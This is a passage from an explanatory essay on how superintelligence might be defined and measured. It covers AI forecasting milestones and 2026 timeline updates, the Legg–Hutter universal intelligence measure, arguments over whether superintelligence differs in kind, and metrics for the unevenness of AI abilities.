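Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both argue that people differ very little on the full scale of possible intelligence. Yudkowsky drew a line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein, with the two humans almost touching. They reason that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so they should differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. An AI that moved steadily along this line would seem stupid for a long time, then pass from dull to brilliant almost at once and, as Bostrom describes it, continue past human level without slowing down.

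The history of AI in particular fields fits this picture badly. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long AI took to go from beginner to champion or expert level. Chess took 40 to 50 years, depending on whether the end point is the first win over a world champion or consistent superiority. Draughts took nearly 40 years, Go more than 30, and the video game StarCraft about 20. On a test of sorting photographs, AI took only about three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

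If AI takes a long time to cross the human range of ability, the range may be wide, or progress may just have been slow. Elo ratings help to distinguish these explanations. A chess beginner might have a rating of 1,000 and a champion about 2,900, so the human range covers about 1,900 points. That is wide compared with the roughly 700 points the best programs have gained since they passed the champions. Go programs have gained more. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 had a rating of 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 points higher two years later. Chess programs may have gained less because they are close to perfect play and have little room left to improve.

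The evidence also does not match the claim, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about general intelligence and the records measure the effects of training as well as talent. A beginner at Go is weak mainly from inexperience, and a genius who has just learned the rules will lose to a dull person who has played for ten years. I expect training to make much more difference than talent in most fields, so the records do not refute Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But a superintelligence has to surpass trained people, so the relevant range is the wider one that includes the effects of training.

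If "human level" means anywhere between a beginner and a champion, AI programs spent decades there in these games. For much of that time they played at amateur strength, and professionals could ignore them. The last stretch, from professional strength to beating a top player, was shorter and varied more. The chess computer Deep Thought reached grandmaster strength in 1988, nine years before its successor beat the world champion. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after it beat the European champion.

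Under the rule of twice the gap, an AI that gains standard deviations at a constant rate takes twice as long to go from the best human to ASI as it took to go from the median professional to the best human. If the first stage took nine years, the second would take eighteen years, and if the first took five months, the second would take ten months. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the second stage.

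### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project used this kind of history in its model, estimating how quickly AI would improve at research taste from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. In April 2026 Kokotajlo set the rate at 3.0 on the model's scale, and his co-author Eli Lifland set it at 2.1. In comments on the project's blog, Lifland calculated that switching Kokotajlo's version to the lower rate would lengthen the time from fully automated coding to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

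The model tracks five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all the coders at a leading AI company | The company works as fast with no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Replace all the researchers too | Its research taste is as good as if every researcher equalled the company's best |
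| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Far outperform them | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best's lead over the median |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| ASI | Far outperform them | It could do those jobs with twice the gap |

In the test for TED-AI and ASI, the system hypothetically gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It does not have to do all the jobs at once.

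The test's 95% threshold specifies how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. It is stricter than 95% of tasks would be, because one weak ability can keep an AI from doing a whole job. A later version of the AC test asks whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company faces that choice, so people who disagreed about whether AC had arrived would have no way to settle it. The project accepted the weakness and said the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

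The larger weakness is in the step from the third row to the fourth. SAR and SIAR are narrow milestones that concern one profession, while TED-AI and ASI require nearly every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". The model represents the whole step by how far beyond SAR an AI must go to count as TED-AI, measured in multiples of the gap between the median researcher and the best. A forecast of ASI from this model therefore depends on an assumption about whether abilities rise together, so it cannot be evidence about whether they do.

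### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier throughout 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Lifland and colleagues reported that it had moved to November 2027 by August. Lifland's median was then January 2030, with a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of AC after October 2070.

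In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030. The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

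Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach this forecast. Extending recent trends in straight lines or simple curves gave dates for SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to the small fraction of runs that matched METR's estimate. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at under 4%, so METR's estimate is a reason to doubt the model as well as to expect SAR sooner. For superintelligence itself, they cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

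Others accept the direction of the change but doubt its size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that people were starting to expect full superintelligence that year. Much of the evidence is unavailable to outsiders. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate as proprietary, and that many premises of the forecasters' arguments are still strongly disputed.

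A deliberate slowdown would delay these dates, though perhaps not by much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models a rule requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. The median delay was about two months for SAR and three and a half to five months for TED-AI.

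## Whether superintelligence differs in kind or in degree

People chose the thresholds described so far, from the 99th percentile to twice the gap between the best and the median. A natural boundary would exist whether or not anyone chose it, because systems on either side would behave differently. Water has such a boundary at its boiling point, even though its temperature rises smoothly until then. The case against a natural boundary for superintelligence begins with a mathematical measure of intelligence as a continuum.

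### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. The formal version is

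Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
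- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

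A toy version has three environments and three agents. In the first environment, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards are hypothetical.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner with more memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the button | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
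| Alternate | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.001 | 0.119 | 0.169 |

The chess program scores lowest by far, which matches Legg and Hutter's verdict on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Adding perfect chess to the last agent would raise its score by only 0.6%.

The two learners differ in kind at one game, but only in degree on the overall score. The simple learner records which action has worked best after each observation. It cannot learn to alternate, however long it plays, because it ignores its own previous action. The other learner can, because it remembers one more step.

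### AIXI and the continuum

Hutter also designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it could be in, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted the observation badly. It then chooses the action with the greatest expected long-term reward across all the environments. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher weighted total.

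No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computing power to improve steadily. AIXI is therefore an upper limit that real systems can approach but not reach.

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, place AGI and ASI on a continuum that ends at that limit. They don't need an exact threshold because they only want to study how AI could get from one part of the scale to a much higher part. A law or a forecast needs a more definite threshold, since somebody has to decide whether superintelligence has arrived.

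A continuous scale could still have a natural boundary, because what systems can do may change abruptly at some point on it, as water does when it boils. Where humans fall on the scale is also unknown. Legg and Hutter thought people would do well in very simple environments but could not say how well people would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

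### Objections to the measure

One objection is that nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Veness accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity.

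Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built a test around Levin complexity, a related quantity that is computable. Each program that solves a problem has a total, its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the problem's Levin complexity is the smallest such total. Each extra bit of Levin complexity doubles the time that a systematic search through all possible programs would take to solve the problem.

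The test asks for the next five terms of a sequence, such as the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. The question-setter starts with the rule and so knows the answer, even when no examinee can find it. Across twelve AI models and 51 questions, success fell as the rule's complexity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, had an estimated chance of less than one in three of correctly answering questions above about 190 bits, and the hardest question was 380 bits. These bit counts are upper estimates, because there might be a shorter rule that nobody found. The test also covers only sequences, which is far narrower than "a wide range of environments".

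A more serious objection is that the score depends on the reference machine. Suppose that in the toy example we use a computer with chess built in, so that chess takes one bit and the other two games each take one bit more than before. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the better learner 0.084, so their order reverses.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. Other machines put AIXI close to the minimum. In one of their examples, an environment with 99.9% of the weight sends the agent to "heaven" (full reward forever) or "hell" (no reward forever) depending on its first action. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, which leaves a gap in the supposed continuum of scores. Making an ordinary machine's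 programs about ten bits longer is enough to reduce their weight by the required factor of a thousand.

Nobody has found a uniquely natural machine, though Leike and Hutter call their worst machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But a machine's simplicity has to be measured using another machine, and a rule that the first must be simple doesn't tell us which other machine to use.

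Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the reference machine, so a rule counts as simple if it is easy to state in ordinary language. This makes the choice of reference machine explicit, but the measurements still depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success fell below a third at 190 bits with one reference model, 178 with another and 283 with a third, although the last figure lies beyond the hardest question that model could certify. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with all three, so the top ranking was more stable than the bit values. A fixed threshold in bits would therefore depend on the reference model.

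The remaining objection is that people don't care about all computable tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. A disease is not more common among a doctor's patients just because a short program can simulate it. Genewein and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks of present or future human interest, or counting only those tasks. Counting only those would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Either change would also require someone to choose which tasks matter, which the measure was meant to avoid.

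### The chimpanzee analogy

The continuum is compatible with a real boundary, so the case for one has to come from how minds or machines behave. The most familiar argument compares people with chimpanzees:

1. Humans understand things, such as quantum theory, that no chimpanzee could understand with any amount of time or teaching.
2. This is because the two species have different brains.
3. The human brain need not be the last step of this kind.
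4. So there could be a mind that understands things no human ever could.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is only partly true, because no human invented quantum theory alone, and a person who grew up without language or writing would not understand it either. Some of the gap comes from accumulated culture, which people can keep adding to. The third premise is the most controversial.

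The astrophysicist Martin Rees has used the analogy to suggest that parts of reality may be beyond human brains. The physicist David Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (quoted in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*) that if our limit is speed or memory, we can overcome it with computers, as we already do with pencil and paper. Any other limit would mean that part of the world has no explanation people could grasp, and Deutsch considers believing this equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

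Deutsch believes there is a boundary, but that humans have already crossed it. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand, and a true AI would be one too. According to *Ep 35*, a podcast interview with Deutsch, this means there is no categorical difference between us and a superintelligent AI.

The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. Even if humans couldn't explain everything in the world, some other possible mind might, so our limits wouldn't imply anything supernatural. A commenter in the online discussion adds that people couldn't think of an idea beyond human thought, so their failure to find one is poor evidence that none exists. Deutsch could reply that the same reasoning would make any claim about hidden realms impossible to refute.

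Universal computation doesn't settle whether superintelligence differs from human intelligence in kind or in degree. A patient child could carry out every step of a calculation in semiconductor physics without understanding the result. Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing, so the universality of computers cannot prove that people are universal explainers.

Deutsch's argument, even if right, concerns what people could understand in principle. A problem that requires a search of 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ candidates, would take eight billion people about five trillion years if each tested one candidate every second. Legg and Hutter make a similar point: solving a problem eventually may take very little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions can be enough. Since definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do in a limited time, a machine that completed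 the 100-bit search in an afternoon could be superintelligent even if people could follow all of its thoughts.

### Self-improvement

A different argument puts the boundary at the point where AI can improve itself without human help. It develops Good's idea of an intelligence explosion:

1. A system can do all the work needed to design a better system.
2. The better system is also better at this work.
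3. Improvements do not become harder to find faster than the systems become better at finding them.
4. So progress speeds up once humans are no longer needed, while just below that point it still depends on their pace.

The third premise determines whether there is an explosion. Suppose each round of improvement produces a gain *r* times as large as the one before. If *r* is 0.9, the gains can never total more than ten times the first. If *r* is 1.1, the gain after 50 more rounds is 117 times the first, and the total has no limit. The two processes look alike at the start, but a sharp boundary at *r* = 1 separates them.

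This boundary depends on the whole research process, including its chips and experiments, so the same AI could be above it at a rich company and below it at a poor one. A seed AI with few other abilities could cross it too. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether self-improvement would explode or fizzle out. They expect physical limits to slow any explosion eventually, but say it could be held back sooner if AI produces new designs faster than anyone can evaluate them.

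The fourth premise makes the removal of humans sound more sudden than it would probably be. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people. If *f* is the share of research work it does, and people do the rest one step at a time, research speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100)

This makes research 9 times faster when AI does 90% of the work, 50 times faster at 99% and 100 times faster at 100%. The speed rises steeply, but automating the last 1% only doubles it. If a tenth of the original research time goes on experiments that nothing can speed up, automating all the rest makes research only 9 times faster. AI already helps with the code, data and chip designs for new AI, so part of the feedback loop exists well before AI does all the work.

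Majumdar points out that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, so a system cannot rely on a perfect certificate that its successor is one. This rules out only schemes that need such a certificate. Engineers improve software by testing it and accepting some mistakes, and an AI could do the same.

### When people stop adding anything

A third possible boundary is the one in the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected, where people no longer improve a system's results:

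1. Below the boundary, a system and people together do better than the system alone.
2. As the system improves, people find fewer mistakes to correct and fewer ideas to add.
3. Eventually their contribution falls to almost nothing on virtually all tasks.
4. People then stop being part of how the work gets done, which is a change in kind.

The argument has the advantage of not requiring a common scale for every ability. If people improve a system's negotiating but not its mathematics, the system has crossed the boundary in mathematics but not in negotiation, whatever its scores are.

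The third premise may fail for a long time after AI overtakes people, as it did in chess. Suppose a system solves 95% of a set of problems and people solve 40%, including some that the system cannot. A team of people and the system will still beat the system alone if the team can recognise which answer is right. The boundary therefore depends on whether people's abilities differ from the system's, as well as on whether they are weaker.

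The fourth premise is also doubtful, because the contribution could shrink gradually, from 20 percentage points to 2 and then to 0.2.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions and that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale with humans near the top. If so, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that year that intelligence is specialised for particular problems and depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He concluded that a brain in isolation could not set off an intelligence explosion.

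Kelly's objection works against Yudkowsky's line from a mouse to Einstein, and against any claim that Υ captures everything important. It does not rule out superintelligence as a region of capability. If one system beats another on every task, it is ahead however many dimensions intelligence has. We need a single scale only when each system leads on some tasks, and even then we can instead count the tasks each one leads on. Kelly could still say that no system will lead on nearly all tasks, but that is a prediction about AI rather than a problem with the concept.

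Chollet's argument that intelligence is specialised draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter argue that the theorem applies when every problem counts equally, whereas their measure gives simple problems more weight. The real world also has regularities that a learner can use in many fields. These points support broad ability, but they don't show that one system could be best at everything.

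Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet its progress has not exploded even as the number of scientists has grown enormously. This is evidence that discoveries become harder to find. But scientists' brains have stayed much the same, whereas self-improving AI would change the researchers as well as their tools. Although Chollet denied that any intelligence is all-purpose, he later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

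### Better equipment or a better intellect

Some critics accept that AI will outperform people but argue that the difference will be one of degree. They expect its advantages to be speed, memory, the ability to be copied and the instant sharing of knowledge, which would let it do more of what people already do without giving it a new kind of thought. On this view, people could understand any of a superintelligence's results if they had enough time.

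In a practical reply, Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that such a group would be a step change from AGI to ASI. The source of the advantage would hardly matter to anyone competing with it. This reply shows that equipment can be enough for superintelligence, but the critics could accept that and still deny a difference in kind.

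A stronger reply is that some of the advantage does not come from equipment. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, including chess. Most progress comes from good guesses about where to search. In the 100-bit problem above, a millionfold increase in speed cuts the search time from five trillion years to five million. Better guesses that reduce the search to 50 bits cut it to less than two days at the original speed.

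Hernández-Orallo's results suggest that current models have this second kind of advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated two-in-three chance of solving sequences with an estimated complexity of about 129 bits, far beyond what any computer could solve by trying every possibility. Some may be simpler than estimated, but the model must still have been guessing well. People guess well too, so this is evidence of an intellect that is better in degree. It leaves open whether any AI has a kind of thought that humans lack.

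### Which boundaries could be measured

The human contribution is the easiest of the three proposed boundaries to test. Researchers could give the same tasks to a system alone and to the system with expert help, then subtract one success rate from the other. If both rates are near 50%, about 200 attempts in each condition are enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points, but detecting a one-point gap takes about 20,000. No experiment can show that the contribution is exactly zero, so researchers have to choose how small a gap to ignore. If the contribution fell suddenly rather than gradually as systems improved, that would still be evidence of a natural boundary.

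Self-improvement can be measured in principle, but this is hard in practice. To estimate *r*, researchers need a unit for the gains between generations of AI, and a record of the human labour and computing power used for each. Even if *r* was above 1 in the past, it might not be in the next round. A company could more easily test whether its AI systems still need human researchers, by letting them run a research project alone and comparing the results with those of a team of people and AI systems. This would test only one of the conditions for an intelligence explosion.

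The chimpanzee analogy does not give a measurable boundary, because nobody can show that humans would never understand something. Mathematicians who fail to follow a machine's proof for ten years might succeed in the eleventh. Researchers could instead set problems with checkable answers and record which ones a system solves but no group of people can solve within a stated time. They would have to choose the time limit and the size of the group, so this test would measure a difference in degree. Deutsch's claim is equally hard to test, since people who fail to understand something may only have had too little time.

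Experiments could separate the effects of equipment and intellect more directly by giving two systems the same computing power, memory and time. If one still solves many more unfamiliar problems, the difference must come from how the systems use those resources.

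## Measuring how uneven an AI's abilities are

A system may become superintelligent in mathematics years before it does in negotiation, wherever we set the boundary. Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI's capability profile relative to that of humans. We define it relative to humans because their abilities are uneven too. For example, almost everyone finds it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two six-digit numbers. An AI with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

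### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could outperform people at some difficult tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. High-level reasoning needed relatively little computing power, while low-level perception, which people find effortless, needed a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

The word "jagged" became common after a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants used AI for realistic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) reports that the AI substantially improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two groups of tasks a "jagged technological frontier". How hard a task seemed to people did not predict which side it was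 on.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness. For example, larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a benchmark, and a model sometimes becomes less accurate when it reasons for longer. Unevenness across tasks is the most relevant kind for superintelligence.

### The jaggedness index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a three-step method for quantifying this unevenness.

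1. For each task, subtract the human average μ from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, *z* = (*x* − μ) / σ, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person.
2. Clip any *z* above a limit *C* to *C*, and any *z* below −*C* to −*C*. Morris and colleagues suggest a limit of 3.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the clipped values. This is the jaggedness index, *J*:

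*J* = √( Σ (*z* − average *z*)² / *N* ), summed over all *N* tasks

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a *J* of 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 did well in 2024.

| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
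|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values. It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, but it improved more on the one where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker, so its profile was smoother.

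### Problems with the index

Because of the clipping limit, the index cannot distinguish superintelligence from very good human performance. With *C* = 3, a system 3 standard deviations above the average person gets the same *z* as one 300 above. The AI Futures Project's threshold for ASI is at least 9 in all the earlier examples, far above the limit.

Clipping can also make a system's abilities seem to become more even when they have not. If its *z* values are 2 and 4, clipping changes them to 2 and 3, and *J* is 0.5. If both abilities then improve by one standard deviation, the values become 3 and 5, which clipping changes to 3 and 3. *J* falls to 0, although the gap between the abilities is the same as before.

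Without the limit, a single extreme score could dominate *J*. If a system had a *z* of 300 on one task and 0 on nine others, *J* would be 90, and changes in the other nine abilities would hardly affect it. Morris and colleagues also suggest a method based on medians, which a single extreme score barely affects. But being extremely far ahead is part of what "superintelligence" means, so a measure that gives extreme scores little weight is poorly suited to it.

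Each test also has a maximum score, and a model that reached both maximums would have a *z* of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so its *J* would be 0.47. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. That score is a *z* of 1.15 and leaves little room for improvement.

The two human baselines also come from different populations. AIME takers qualified through an earlier contest, so they are much better at mathematics than most people, while the puzzle scores come from a general sample. If the mathematics baseline also came from ordinary adults, Gemini 3 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 on AIME, and its *J* would be about 1.3 instead of 0.91.

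The result also depends on which tasks are on the list and how finely we divide them. In the table below, we start with Gemini 3 Pro's two scores and change only the list.

| List of tasks | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and puzzles | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics split into three tasks, each with a *z* of 2.29 | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| Puzzles split into three tasks, each with a *z* of 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
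| Mathematics split into three tasks, with *z* values of 3.00, 2.29 and 1.58 | 1.83 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics, puzzles and a new test with a *z* of −3 | −0.08 | 2.19 |

Splitting a task can therefore lower *J* or raise it, depending on whether the split reveals new differences. Real lists vary far more in length than these. Morris and colleagues mention one with 232 work activities and another with about 14,000 skills, while psychologists' lists of broad cognitive abilities usually have ten to twenty entries.

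The last row resembles what happened in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation released a third set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that leading models scored under 1% at its launch, while people scored 100%. If everyone in the human sample has a perfect score, the standard deviation is zero and any model that does worse has a *z* of minus infinity, which clipping raises to −3. Adding one such test would more than double a model's *J*, even though the model itself had not changed.

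Comparisons of *J* therefore mean little unless the tasks, the human samples and the limit stay the same. Even then, *J* measures only how spread out the abilities are. A system that is slightly worse than people at everything and one that is far better at everything can both have a *J* of 0.

### The ten-ability AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that measures an AI's overall level of ability and also shows how uneven its abilities are. Under its definition, an AGI has to be at least as versatile and as proficient at cognitive work as an adult with a good education. Its test for AGI adapts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people perform on different ability tests.

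The score covers ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower parts. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2% each. Evaluators can use any suitable questions for each part, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
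|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as the plot of a film a user had shown it the previous weekend. Users can partly work around this by giving a model long documents to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

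The project's website still listed only these two scores in August 2026, and GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

One objection is that a test designed for people may measure something different in an AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that standardising a test's procedure makes its results repeatable, but does not show that it measures the same ability in people and AIs. A person who can repeat a long list of words probably has a good memory for other things too, but we can't assume the same of a language model.

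Another objection is that the abilities should not be weighted equally. A zero for either speed or memory storage lowers the total score by 10 percentage points. But Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that cannot store memories can never build on its experience. Reynolds proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability is associated with general intelligence in people. In one example, reasoning gets 14%, memory storage 7% and speed 6%.

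These weights do not solve the problem. They raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64% because they give memory storage less weight. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

The weights matter less near the top of the scale. A system can reach 100% only with full marks on all ten abilities, whatever the weights. Under equal weights, each ability contributes at most 10%, so a score of 95% rules out a zero on any ability, although one could still be at half marks. Like percentiles, the score stops at 100, so it cannot measure superintelligence.

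### Mean, minimum and share of tasks

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares several ways of averaging scores for the same ten abilities. The ordinary mean lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalises weaknesses more, and the harmonic mean penalises them more still. The strictest rule takes only the lowest score. Fourati's own measure averages over a range of rules from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean.

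Under this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% (the total in an early version of its profile) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%. These figures depend on how the calculation treats a score of zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would give about 39%.

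As outside support for the 24% figure, Fourati notes that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence because those puzzles do not test long-term memory. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on them a few months after GPT-5's release.

How we combine an AI's abilities into one measure also affects when we would call it superintelligent. A hypothetical AI might have five abilities, each scored so that 100 is the level at which it far outperforms the best humans.

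| Ability | Score in 2026 | Gain per year | Year it reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 20 | 2027 |
| Programming | 70 | 15 | 2028 |
| Medical diagnosis | 60 | 10 | 2030 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 5 | 2036 |
| Long-term memory | 0 | 5 | 2046 |

| Rule for superintelligence | Year |
|---|---|
| Mean of at least 100 | 2030 |
| Geometric mean of at least 100 | 2032 |
| At least 100 on 80% of abilities | 2036 |
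| Mean of at least 95, counting no ability as more than 100 | 2041 |
| Minimum of at least 100 | 2046 |

The mean gives the earliest date, when memory is still at only 22, because very high scores in some abilities offset low scores in others. For the same reason, it would count a chess engine as superintelligent. The minimum has the opposite fault, since it rises only when the weakest ability improves, and one low score is enough to disqualify a system.

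Burnell and colleagues use minimum rules when they describe a system that is above the human median, or at the 99th percentile, on all ten of the faculties they list. Most people would probably fail even the median test. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would pass it. The true share is higher because human abilities tend to go together.

A minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system's true level is 100 on each of ten abilities, and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the lowest of the ten results will be about 92 on average. With a hundred abilities it will be about 87, so a longer list makes the system look worse.

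The share of abilities above the threshold, often called coverage, comes closest to the usual definition. Its main weakness is that it does not measure how far the other abilities fall below the threshold, so the system would pass in 2036 even if it had no long-term memory. A combined rule could require a score of 100 on 80% of abilities and at least 60 on the rest, which the system would meet in 2038. Morris and colleagues similarly describe AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes above it. They expect a system with a low floor to have limited effects on society, even if some of its abilities were very strong.

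### Gaps in what a model knows

One of several proposed explanations for jaggedness is Gans's economic model, in which tasks lie along a line and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. Between these points it has to estimate, and its expected error is greatest in the middle of a long gap.

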